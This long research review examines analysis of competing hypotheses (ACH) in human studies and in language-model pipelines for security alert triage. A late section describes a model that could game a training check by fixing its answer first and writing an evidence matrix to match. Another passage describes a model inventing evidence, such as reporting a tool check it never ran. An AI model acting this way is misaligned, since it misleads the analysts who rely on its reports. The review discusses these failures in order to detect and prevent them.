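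Later tests found less benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith found it reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, which are changes in judgment caused by the order in which evidence arrives. Her participants were 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis. In Maegherman's study, 191 law students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt by similar amounts. There was little bias left for ACH to remove, possibly because reading about bias had been enough to reduce it.

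Experienced analysts may not have much of this bias. In the second study in the 2024 paper by Dhami and colleagues, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, who were not told to follow ACH, received matrices with the consistency marks already filled in. In one matrix, hypothesis A had 9 points for it and 10 against, while B had 6 for and 4 against, so people who looked only at support would choose A and people who looked at both sides would choose B. A second matrix separated people who looked at both sides from people who counted only the points against. By this test, 66% weighed both sides, 19% relied on support alone and 15% relied on contradictions alone, as ACH recommends.

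The analysts then saw another matrix twice, the second time with labels showing that the leading hypothesis rested on unreliable sources. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only three of the nine who counted contradictions did. Nine people is a small sample, but the result is a concern because analysts using the method are supposed to take credibility into account.

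The first study in that paper tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university staff and students. With hypotheses across the top, as Heuer recommends, 62% chose the answer that had more support but also more evidence against it. With hypotheses down the left, 39% did, and with the evidence written out in paragraphs, 67% did. Reading along a row may make it easier to total up the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. But Heuer's advice to work row by row was about filling in the matrix, and these participants only had to read a finished one.

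### Whether it makes judgments more accurate

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early experiment on structured methods in 2000 with analysts at military intelligence centres. The Federation of American Scientists later summarised his paper as showing significant advantages for these methods. Cheikes and colleagues describe a more mixed result, in which analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not the other. Both problems had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence.

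The experiment with the four tribes is a stronger test because the correct answer can be calculated. The table combines results from both papers. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability an analyst gave for a tribe and the probability calculated with Bayes' theorem.

| Measure | ACH group | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
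| Average error | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between a fact's rated and calculated usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so the experiment can't establish that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. Mandel and colleagues also found that the two groups ranked the hypotheses about equally poorly, which matters if ACH claims only to rank them. Twenty of the 25 ACH analysts had at least one tie between tribes, against 3 of 16 in the other group. A five-point scale produces ties easily, and a tie between "maintenance" and "intruder" doesn't help anyone decide what to do with an alert.

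The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at judging which facts were informative. Among them, however, this skill was almost unrelated to accuracy, whereas untrained analysts who recognised the useful facts also tended to give better probabilities. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the matrix directs attention to individual facts but offers only a crude way to combine them.

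The population shares probably mattered too. Without them, the same Bayesian calculation puts Acanda, the smallest tribe, first with 36% and Conda second with 33%. An analyst who ignored the shares could therefore read all 12 facts correctly and still choose the wrong tribe. The starting shares are much more uneven in security alerts.

#### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues then improved the probabilities without retraining anyone, by changing each analyst's four answers as little as possible so that they added up to 100%. If someone gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the correction took 5 points off each. Across all 50 analysts, this cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total instead cut it to 13. After the correction, the ACH group and the other group were almost equally accurate, so most of the extra error with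 ACH came from totals that were too high.

Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain came from combining the answers of the first two or three people.

These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is. An analyst who ignored every fact and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's and about the same as a typical corrected answer's. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because extreme values cancel out. But it made the ranking of the tribes more accurate only when the answers came from real analysts. They did have some information about which tribe was likelier, and averaging revealed it by cancelling their individual errors.

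Real evidence is rarely fully reliable, so Karvetski and Mandel tested 227 people using sources that varied in reliability and information that varied in credibility. ACH still did not make people's probabilities more consistent with one another than using no technique did.

### Considering the opposite and arguing against the group

Some methods related to ACH are simpler and don't use a matrix. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. According to Dhami and colleagues (2019), this made people less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their views. It also worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, probably because people already think they are being fair, while considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. Faced with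 the change ticket, an investigator could ask whether it would accept an equally unverified record that pointed to an intruder.

A 2024 paper by Dhami and colleagues cites studies of police-style investigations in which people relied less on evidence for their initial position when they actively considered other scenarios. These studies concern how people treat evidence and don't establish that they identify the culprit more often.

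A devil's advocate is someone given the job of arguing against the group. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned advocates with sincere dissenters and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the people who heard them. A group can treat an advocate's objections as a formality if it knows the advocate is playing a part, whereas real disagreement is a sign that a colleague has seen the evidence differently. The experiment measured the thinking that dissent provoked, though, and a group can think more originally and still reach the wrong conclusion.

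A study of ACH in teams fits this explanation. In 2008, Convertino and colleagues gave nine teams of three students a shared version of the method. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of team, but it was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. All the teams used ACH, so the study can't show whether the method helped, and nine teams are too few for firm conclusions. It does suggest that filling in a matrix together doesn't make up for a lack of different opinions at the start.

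### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence work is very different from these experiments, since an analyst rarely has a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages and a prisoner who can't lie. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a matrix is meant to help when there is too much to remember, and the tribe problem fits on one page. The Iowa experiment, with its 60 items, is closer to the intended use, and ACH had no measurable effect on the experienced analysts in it.

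Participants also received most of what an investigator has to find. In the tribe task, almost everyone in both groups listed all four hypotheses, since the instructions named them. The task therefore couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which may be the most important step in alert triage. Maegherman's students did choose what evidence to collect, and ACH made no difference, but they were asked whether the suspect was guilty, so they already had the two explanations to compare.

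Heuer also argued that a matrix can help teams by combining the knowledge of different specialists and showing exactly where they disagree. If two analysts reach different verdicts on the finance computer, for example, their matrices might show that they disagree only about whether the ticket is genuine, which somebody can check. This is a sensible use, but nobody has tested it well. Convertino's study had no comparison teams working without ACH, and in most of the other experiments people worked alone for a few hours at most.

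Even if the matrix doesn't improve the original judgment, it leaves a record that a supervisor can read later. In the tribe experiment, though, nine of the 25 analysts gave a conclusion that didn't follow from their matrix, so a supervisor who took it as an account of their reasoning would have been misled. But the supervisor could also have noticed the mismatch and asked about it, which would be impossible with a bare verdict. A better-designed record may help further. In a 2015 study of 20 students, a version of ACH that also asked for underlying assumptions and critical questions made their reasoning more complete and easier to repeat. Dhami and colleagues, who cite the study in their 2019 paper, point out that nobody knows whether this version makes the answers more accurate.

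### Which findings could carry over to a language model

Results that follow from arithmetic should apply to any user of the method. A model that counts inconsistencies and ignores base rates will make the same errors in the tribe task as a person would. Making probabilities add up to 100% is equally useful whoever produced them. The benefit of averaging is less certain to carry over to models, because averaging works by cancelling errors that differ between judges. Several runs of one model lack the different backgrounds of fifty analysts and may all make the same mistake.

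The benefits of relieving human memory are the least likely to transfer to language models. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier studies, Whitesmith concludes that the amount of information and the need to recall it probably influence how much the order of evidence matters. A model can keep all 60 items about the Iowa in its input and reread them before each rating, though it may have order effects of its own. The advantage of putting hypotheses in rows may also be specific to people. Dhami and colleagues (2024) explain it partly by the wider horizontal field of human vision and the habit of reading across a page, neither of which applies to a model that receives the table as a sequence of text.

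Army officers can quietly ignore a procedure they dislike, but software can require a mark in every cell before it accepts a verdict, and it can calculate the totals itself. That would remove the mismatch between the matrix and the conclusion that Dhami and colleagues found in 2019. It would also enforce Heuer's counting rule exactly, including the part that most of the trained analysts chose not to follow.

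## Language models that fill in the matrix

A language model can apply ACH to an alert in two ways. In the simpler one, the model receives a single prompt describing Heuer's steps and produces the hypotheses, the evidence, a mark in every cell, the totals and the verdict in one response. In the other, a program calls the model once for hypotheses and again for evidence, makes further calls to fill in the cells, and then adds up the marks itself.

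The single prompt needs no new software, so it is easier to try. But the model writes the matrix from top to bottom, and everything it has written affects what it writes next. If its first paragraph says that the change ticket explains the finance alert, it will fill in every cell with that sentence in its context. It also has to count the marks itself and may give a verdict that doesn't match them, as some of the trained analysts did in the tribe experiment.

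A pipeline can avoid both problems. The call that rates the new internet address against the intruder hypothesis can contain only that item and that hypothesis, without the ticket or a draft verdict. Code then counts the marks the same way every time. This takes more calls. The finance matrix has four items and three hypotheses, so rating each cell separately takes 12 calls for the cells alone.

A designer could instead ask for a whole row in one call. That cuts the number of calls to four and lets the model compare the three hypotheses on the same item, as Heuer wanted analysts to do in step 3. Separate calls keep the mark for one hypothesis from influencing the others, but the model may then use "weakly consistent" slightly differently each time.

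### A matrix scored in code

*Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, by Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, describes a pipeline called EMR-ACH that uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to forecast events from news articles. For example, it forecasts whether a company's earnings will beat, meet or miss analysts' expectations. The possible answers to each question are the hypotheses.

First, the model takes each pair of hypotheses and lists observable signs that would be much more common under one than under the other. Aperstein and colleagues call these signs indicators. With three hypotheses there are three pairs, and three indicators per pair make nine. The model then rates how strongly each indicator implies each hypothesis, choosing one of five phrases from "strongly implies" to "strongly disconfirms", and the code turns the phrase into a number between −1 and 1. Next, the program retrieves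 ten articles, and the model rates from 0 to 1 how clearly each article shows each indicator. Finally, the code calculates a score for each hypothesis *h*:

Score(*h*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ⱼ × *A*ᵢⱼ × *I*ⱼₕ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is how clearly article *i* shows indicator *j*, and *I*ⱼₕ is how strongly indicator *j* implies hypothesis *h*. The weight *d*ⱼ is the variance of indicator *j*'s ratings across the hypotheses. The method selects the hypothesis with the highest score.

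The finance case shows how this works. In the table below, the ratings are invented, and each indicator appears in only one record.

| Indicator | H1: maintenance | H2: intruder | H3: faulty script | Weight (variance) | How clearly the record shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work at this place and time | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Contact with a new address | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
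| Administrator account ran a script | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.425 | | |

For maintenance, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The script run has a variance of zero, so the code ignores it, which automates Heuer's fourth step. The model also rates what each indicator would mean before it reads any articles, so it can't adjust those ratings to suit what it finds.

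The formula adds up support as well as contradiction, which brings it closer to Bayes' theorem than Heuer's count of inconsistencies is. But it has no term for base rates, and its weights exaggerate the difference between strong and weak evidence. If an indicator has ratings of +1 and −1 for two hypotheses, the variance is 1 and the indicator adds 2 to the gap between their scores. If the ratings are +0.5 and −0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the indicator adds only 0.25. Evidence half as strong therefore counts for one eighth as much, whereas in the logarithmic version of Bayes' theorem it would count for half as much.

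Missing evidence has no effect on the score. Suppose the investigator looks for a change ticket and there isn't one. An analyst would count that against the "planned work" hypothesis, since most approved jobs have a ticket. In the formula, the rating for that hypothesis is 0 and adds nothing to its score, as if nobody had looked. A designer could fix this by adding "no ticket exists" as a separate indicator.

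Repeated evidence causes the opposite problem, because the formula sums over articles. If the investigator also retrieves the calendar entry that the ticket system created automatically, and the model gives it 0.9 as well, maintenance rises to 0.7 and the intruder falls to −0.05. Aperstein and colleagues built an optional step that groups near-identical facts from different articles into one. This would help here if it grouped the ticket with the calendar entry, which record the same fact in two formats.

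The work of Aperstein and colleagues does not yet show whether the method makes better forecasts. In their draft from spring 2026, the accuracy tables for EMR-ACH contain only placeholders, although they already conclude that structured reasoning beats free-form reasoning. In a small pilot on 79 prediction-market questions, two ordinary prompts failed to beat always choosing the more common answer, which is right about 83% of the time. Dismissing every alert can look accurate for the same reason. To avoid this problem, they plan to report their main results only on cases in which the outcome broke with the previous pattern. A security team could similarly test its investigator mainly on real attacks.

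### The ACH prompt on exam questions

The single-prompt approach has published results, but they come from exams. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions from three collections: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question; and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, the program collected five answers with their reasoning. A deciding model then read them all and gave the final answer.

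One version of the prompt asked the deciding model only for a final judgment. Another laid out an ACH procedure with Heuer's matrix and counting rule. This second version also told the model to review its marks for bias, argue against the hypothesis it had picked, and explain why it had rejected the others.

The table shows the average of the accuracy scores on the three exams. In each row, the same model gave the five answers and made the final decision.

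| Model | Answering alone | Deciding with a plain prompt | Deciding with the ACH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 66.3% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.5% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.2% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| Average | 65.9% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

The ACH prompt raised the average by two points, while the plain prompt and several voting methods barely changed it. The four weaker models each gained one to five points, but GPT-4, the strongest, lost almost two.

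Most of GPT-4's loss came from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 69.0% alone, 71.2% with the plain deciding prompt and 64.2% with the ACH prompt. Reading five answers didn't cause the loss, since the plain prompt helped, so the seven-point gap between the two deciding prompts must come mainly from the ACH procedure. The average across the five models went from 47.9% to 48.0% on this exam, so the ACH prompt gave no overall benefit on the hardest questions.

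Zhao and colleagues don't test why GPT-4 got worse, but Heuer's counting rule is a plausible cause. On many exam questions, one correct derivation settles the answer. In a matrix, that derivation is a single row, and a model that counts contradictions may give it no more weight than a loose remark from another answer. This could hurt a model that usually finds the right derivation more than one that usually guesses.

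The results are also evidence against using a small model to fill in the matrix for a larger one. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-4, applied the ACH prompt to GPT-4's answers, accuracy fell to 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, almost 11 points below GPT-4 alone, and dropped by ten points on MMLU. This suggests that if a security team used a large model to run the searches and a small one to score the evidence, the small model could reject correct conclusions that the large one had reached.

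An exam question, unlike an investigation, lists the possible answers, so the models never had to think of an explanation. The "evidence" also consisted of arguments that models had written, so no model had to search for records, notice that any were missing or decide which to trust.

### Training with the matrix, then without it

Zhao and colleagues used the ACH procedure mainly to train a model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the first stage, the model earned points for the correct format, the correct answer and reasoning that followed the ACH steps.

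In the second stage, they gradually took the procedure away. Each training question came with either the full ACH prompt or a shorter one, and the probability of the full prompt followed the formula

*p* = ½ (1 + cos π*t*)

where *t* runs from 0 at the start of the stage to 1 at the end. The full prompt therefore appears every time at first, 85% of the time a quarter of the way through, half the time at the midpoint, and never at the end. The strict check on the ACH steps also gave way to a looser one that measured how similar the model's reasoning was to the procedure. Removing the procedure all at once made the training collapse.

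| Version | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 78.5% | 65.2% | 96.0% |
| Plain prompt | 72.6% | 52.5% | 89.0% |
| First stage only (full ACH procedure) | 68.1% | 49.4% | 84.0% |
| Second stage only | 71.5% | 52.1% | 89.7% |

The model trained only to follow the full procedure did worse than the plain prompt on every exam. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rigid adherence to the procedure makes it harder to handle new questions. The model that learned the procedure and then trained without it did best by a wide margin on MMLU-Pro. (The gap on ARC-Challenge is less certain, because other results in the same paper put the two-stage model at 88.4% and 89.5% on that exam.)

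It also did well on exams it had not trained on. After training on MMLU-Pro, it scored 80.8% on MMLU, higher than the version trained on MMLU itself. So what it learned wasn't limited to one exam's style of question, but this test didn't cover tasks in which the model has to gather its own evidence.

For stronger models, these results suggest that the full matrix may be more useful as a lesson in comparing explanations than as a form to fill in every time. A capable model probably already compares explanations in its own reasoning, and a fixed procedure can replace that reasoning with something cruder. The trained model also helped less when the answers came from GPT-4. It scored 71.0% on GPT-4's MMLU-Pro answers, about the same as GPT-4 scored with a plain deciding prompt and no special training. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and one model is weak evidence about all strong models.

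### Murder mysteries

A murder mystery resembles an investigation more than an exam does, because its clues are scattered through a story and several suspects could be guilty. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) used techniques from criminal investigators and intelligence analysts to build a method called PRISM. It beat general-purpose prompting strategies on all ten language models they tested, large and small.

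Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Filtering out irrelevant information accounted for some of the improvement, and the stage that structures the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the rest. They conclude that telling a model what to analyse works better than having it explore more lines of reasoning.

The stories come from *MuSR* (2023), a benchmark that builds each mystery from a hidden list of facts. The murderer is always the only suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The stories also contain suspicious facts that have no bearing on the answer, such as a suspect's gang membership. A method that makes the model check each suspect systematically is therefore close to the rule that generated the puzzle.

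Security alerts follow no such rule. An intruder may leave no trace of one of the three, and an innocent administrator always has the means and the opportunity. PRISM's results support giving a model a list of specific things to check under each hypothesis, but a security team would have to write that list from its own knowledge and could leave out an important item.

### Proposing explanations for real incidents

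Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whether models can come up with explanations themselves, rather than being given them with the question as in exams and murder mysteries. They collected 988 documents that experts had written after reaching a conclusion, such as research papers and accident reports, and removed the conclusions and any statement of cause. The models were given the remaining facts and had to propose explanations worth checking, with evidence for each. The 146 cases about IT operations come from published reports on system failures and are the closest match to security alerts in any of these studies.

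Fifteen models did the task twice, first answering directly and then with access to a library of 12 analytic techniques, several of which they could run in sequence. The techniques were adapted from a handbook that Heuer co-wrote and included ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology. A separate model then compared pairs of answers without knowing their source. Its preferences determined each model's rating, which started at 1500.

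The techniques made almost no difference on average, but their effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58, while the other two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gained about 7 and 6. Stronger models didn't benefit systematically more or less than weaker ones (the rank correlation was −0.10), which complicates the lesson from GPT-4's exam scores.

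| Model | All six fields | IT operations only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | −10 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | +51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +27 | +43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +32 |

The results for IT failures were somewhat better. Ten of the 15 models improved, and the average gain was 13 points, where about 380 points separated the best and worst entries. Opus's large loss came mostly from the scientific fields, where the task was to propose one main hypothesis. It lost between 75 and 129 points there, but less than 20 in each of the three fields that called for several competing explanations. Neither the overall ranking nor another model's result predicts the effect, so a team building an alert investigator would have to test its own model on its own kind of case.

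This comparison can't show what ACH contributed, because each model picked its own combination from the library. The judge also rated the proposals on qualities such as grounding in the facts, breadth and usefulness, not on whether the list included the real cause. In IT operations, it rated three models' direct answers above the explanations taken from the original failure reports. Experts' rankings of the models agreed closely with the judge's overall, but the experts worked in biomedicine, finance and the social sciences. The IT reports also had no date limit, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

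### Where an automated matrix can fail

#### Missing hypotheses

In several of the runs that Zhong and colleagues read, particularly those using the analytic techniques, the model worked out several plausible explanations but submitted only a few. They call this candidate compression. They found it by reading the records of individual runs, so they can't say how common it is.

For the finance computer, this would mean that an investigator first considers a stolen account, then hands over a matrix with columns only for maintenance and a faulty script. The matrix would look complete, and maintenance would come out as the best explanation. This can easily happen with a single prompt, because the model can rewrite its list at any point. A pipeline can store the first list in code and keep each column unless the model names a record that contradicts it, as Heuer's first step requires. The code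 can also add an intruder column to the matrix for every alert, so that the model can't leave out the explanation that would be most harmful to miss.

Asking the same model for more answers won't necessarily produce the missing explanation. Zhao and colleagues say the quality and variety of the proposed hypotheses limit their method. When they gave the deciding model more answers on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose for a capable model such as GPT-4 but fell for Mistral 7B, apparently because the additional weak answers added more noise than information.

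#### Invented evidence

A model that fills in a matrix may add rows that no record supports. Aperstein and colleagues measured this in an optional part of their pipeline, where GPT-4o mini splits news articles into single facts. A second model compared each fact with its source article. With the first version of the prompt, it confidently judged 15.5% of the facts unsupported.

A later version required the model to cite the paragraph each fact came from and to copy a passage word for word. Code then rejected any fact whose passage didn't appear in the article. The unsupported share fell only to 11.8%. It reached roughly zero after Aperstein and colleagues also excluded two news sites that kept republishing old stories as if they were new. A copied passage proves that the words are in the source, but the model can still misread them or attach the wrong date, and the source itself can be misleading.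 These rates also depend on the second model's judgments, which can be wrong.

Logs should be easier to check than news. Each row of the finance matrix could give the ID of a log record, and code could fetch that record and compare its account, time and address with what the model wrote. The same check would catch an investigator that reports a clean VirusTotal result without having called VirusTotal, since there would be no stored result to match. The search for later logins found nothing, so there is no record to cite. That row should instead include the search itself, with its account and time window, so that a reader can see how little it covered.

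#### Unstable marks

The model may mark the same cell differently on another run. In the finance example scored with the EMR-ACH formula, maintenance leads the intruder by 0.25 to 0.175. If the model rates how clearly the ticket shows planned work at 0.7 instead of 0.9, maintenance falls to 0.15, the intruder rises to 0.225, and the verdict changes from "dismiss" to "escalate". Few people could say which rating was better.

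Aperstein and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Repeated runs of the same prompt are then nearly identical, but a slightly different wording might still produce a different mark, and a stable mark isn't necessarily correct. The exam results measure final answers, so they don't show how reliable the cells were. A security team could measure this by having the model mark the same cells several times with reworded prompts, then calculating the verdict for each set of marks. If the verdicts differ, the case is too close for the matrix to settle, and escalating it is the safer choice.

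Using five phrases instead of a numerical scale may reduce the variation, since the model has fewer ratings to choose from. But it also produces more ties, as in the tribe experiment.

#### A matrix written to support a chosen verdict

The most worrying failure is a matrix that looks like careful analysis but was written to fit an answer the model had already chosen. Zhao and colleagues' first training stage shows how this could arise. The scoring program checked that the reasoning had the form of an ACH analysis and that the final answer was correct, but it could not check whether individual marks were right. A model could therefore earn full points by working out the answer first and then writing a table that agreed with it. This hardly matters in an exam, where the answer is what counts, but in a security investigation the human analyst may read the matrix as the reason for the verdict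 and trust it accordingly.

Separate calls make this harder but don't rule it out. A call that rates the new address for the maintenance hypothesis usually needs some background about the incident, and if that background mentions the ticket, the model may already lean towards maintenance. A simple test would be to rate the address with and without the ticket in the background. The rating should stay the same, because the ticket doesn't change how often planned jobs contact new servers. If the rating changes, the ticket is influencing two rows.

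A person can also inspect the reasoning behind a mark if the system records it. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this that uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument instead of an ACH matrix. The tool separates a claim and its evidence from the warrant, which is the assumption that connects them, and from the conditions under which the claim would fail. For the finance computer, the claim is that the script was maintenance, the evidence is the ticket, and the warrant is that only staff who plan the work write such tickets. A matrix would record only that the ticket is "consistent" with maintenance.

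The language model in GroundWork can suggest changes to the argument, but they take effect only after a person accepts them. The material that the system first extracts from the documents stays fixed throughout the analysis, and each later addition is labeled with its source. A system that investigates alerts could use the same division, keeping log records that the model can't alter separate from the model's interpretations.

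Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system. They distinguished the role a piece of evidence played in an argument from how much they trusted it, which depended on factors such as its source and age. The finance ticket needs both judgments. It strongly supports maintenance if it is genuine, but an investigator that records only "consistent" leaves out whether the ticket can be trusted.

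## Asking one model to consider other explanations

A security team can tell its investigator model to think of other explanations before it decides. Such an alternative-explanation prompt is often only a sentence or two long, while a matrix needs a long prompt or a program around the model. A team can add the short prompt to a working system in minutes. Tests of these prompts have had mixed results, which seem to depend largely on whether the prompt makes the model look for new evidence or only reconsider the evidence it already has.

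### Five instructions for the finance alert

The table gives five forms of the instruction, worded for the finance computer.

| Form | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| List alternatives first | "Before you give a verdict, list at least three explanations for the script run at 02:13, including a stolen account. For each, name a log search that could rule it out." |
| Argue the opposite | "You have concluded that this was approved maintenance. Make the strongest case you can that an intruder ran the script." |
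| State what would change the verdict | "Name the record your verdict depends on most. What would the verdict be if that record were false? Check it before you answer." |
| Fill in a counter-evidence field | "Counter-evidence (required): at least one record that weakens your verdict, with its log ID. If you found none, list the searches you ran." |
| Review the answer | "Reread your investigation, correct any mistakes and give a final verdict." |

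The first form asks for alternatives before the model reaches a verdict, so they will probably get fairer treatment than ones added afterward. In the finance case, the list should lead to searches beyond the one account already checked. But the model can still list an alternative without investigating it, for example by writing "stolen account" and rejecting the idea in the next sentence.

A model that argues against its first verdict acts as its own devil's advocate, but it works from records it gathered while it favoured maintenance. If it searched only for later logins by one account, it has little material for a case against maintenance, and a weak counter-argument can make the first verdict look stronger than it is. Letting the model run a few more searches before it argues would reduce this problem.

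The third form resembles Heuer's sixth step and, for the finance computer, should send the model back to check the ticket. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Meng, Tang and colleagues suggest a variant for research on attackers and their methods. The model checks whether its conclusion would change if the victim's industry, the region or the date were different. If so, the conclusion rests on details that shouldn't matter, and the model should lower its confidence or decline to answer.

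*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth form, used in a system that looks for the causes of software failures in driverless mining trucks. Every explanation the system proposes must include at least one entry of counter-evidence, even if the entry only states that the model found none. A program can check that the field isn't empty, but not whether the entry matters. For example, an investigator could pass the check by writing that the finance script ran at night, which is true of most maintenance.

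Asking the model to review its answer is the least specific of the five instructions. It doesn't specify an explanation to consider, a record to check or a search to run, and the model rereads its own reasoning with its first verdict still in context (same-context review).

### Looking for evidence against the first idea

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's number puzzle. A model saw three numbers, guessed the hidden rule, proposed three new numbers, learned whether they fitted the rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. Someone who suspects "ascending even numbers" learns more from trying 3, 7, 12 than from trying 8, 10, 12, because 8, 10, 12 also fits the broader rule "ascending numbers". All the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess.

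Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and build a new one with the opposite property. The other was to describe two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't, with neutral names for the two kinds instead of "yes" and "no". The table shows the average share of puzzles solved, calculated from the results for each model. The upper row covers models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because they can answer with or without it.

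| | Plain prompt | Think in opposites | Describe both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions clearly helped the reasoning models. For the others, thinking in opposites brought a small gain and describing both rules a small loss.

Long reasoning alone did not stop Qwen3-32B from mostly proposing triples that agreed with its guess. Without reasoning, it proposed one triple that contradicted its guess for every two that agreed, and with reasoning only one for every seven. It still solved more puzzles with reasoning (41% against 33%), and the instruction to think in opposites raised that to 61%. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, from October 2026, reports a similar result for anchoring, the pull of a number or idea that comes first. A bigger reasoning budget didn't reduce anchoring, but asking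 the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced it on all five test questions. One model moved the other way, and five questions are too few for a firm result.

Someone investigating an alert makes a comparable choice with each search. Looking up the ticket mostly tests whether the maintenance explanation is consistent, while checking whether other computers contacted the same address could contradict it. But the puzzle is easier than an investigation. Every test gets a truthful answer, the model can run dozens of them, and the hidden rules were mostly broad, which is when triples that break the guessed rule help most. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can expose the mistake just as well.

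General warnings about bias are riskier than instructions to run a particular kind of test. *CogBias* (2026) tested debiasing instructions on three models, one type of bias at a time. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on questions with misleading wording, but fell by 11.6 points on questions about giving bad news too much weight and by 21.0 points on questions about preferring small early rewards. One suggested reason is that the instructions interfere with valid rules of thumb. In triage, the valid rule of thumb is that most alerts are harmless, so telling an investigator to distrust its first impression may well produce false alarms along with the missed attacks it catches.

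### Holding back a verdict: results from medicine

Doctors call settling on a diagnosis too early premature closure, and the most direct recent tests of prompts against it are medical. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models exam questions with the correct option removed and allowed them to abstain. They also used ordinary health questions and 191 requests that doctors had written to push a model into unsafe advice. In a second run, they added a safety prompt that told the models to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, escalate urgent cases and refuse unsafe requests.

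Each cell shows how often the model committed itself when it should have held back, first with the plain prompt and then with the safety prompt.

| Model | Exam questions with no right answer | Health questions | Requests meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
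| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model on every task, but much of the problem remained. On the exam questions, the average fell from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on questions that did have an answer. Grok 3 improved most but also lost the most accuracy on those questions.

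The models held back much more often when a case sounded dangerous. Among health questions that lacked context, the models given the plain prompt answered too soon on 81% of those that sounded mild and 19% of those that sounded urgent. If models investigating alerts behave the same way, they will be least careful with alerts that look routine, and competent intruders try to make their activity look routine. The finance alert looks routine because it has a ticket and an ordinary administrator account. However, the experiment involved no alerts, and language models did most of the scoring of the open-ended answers.

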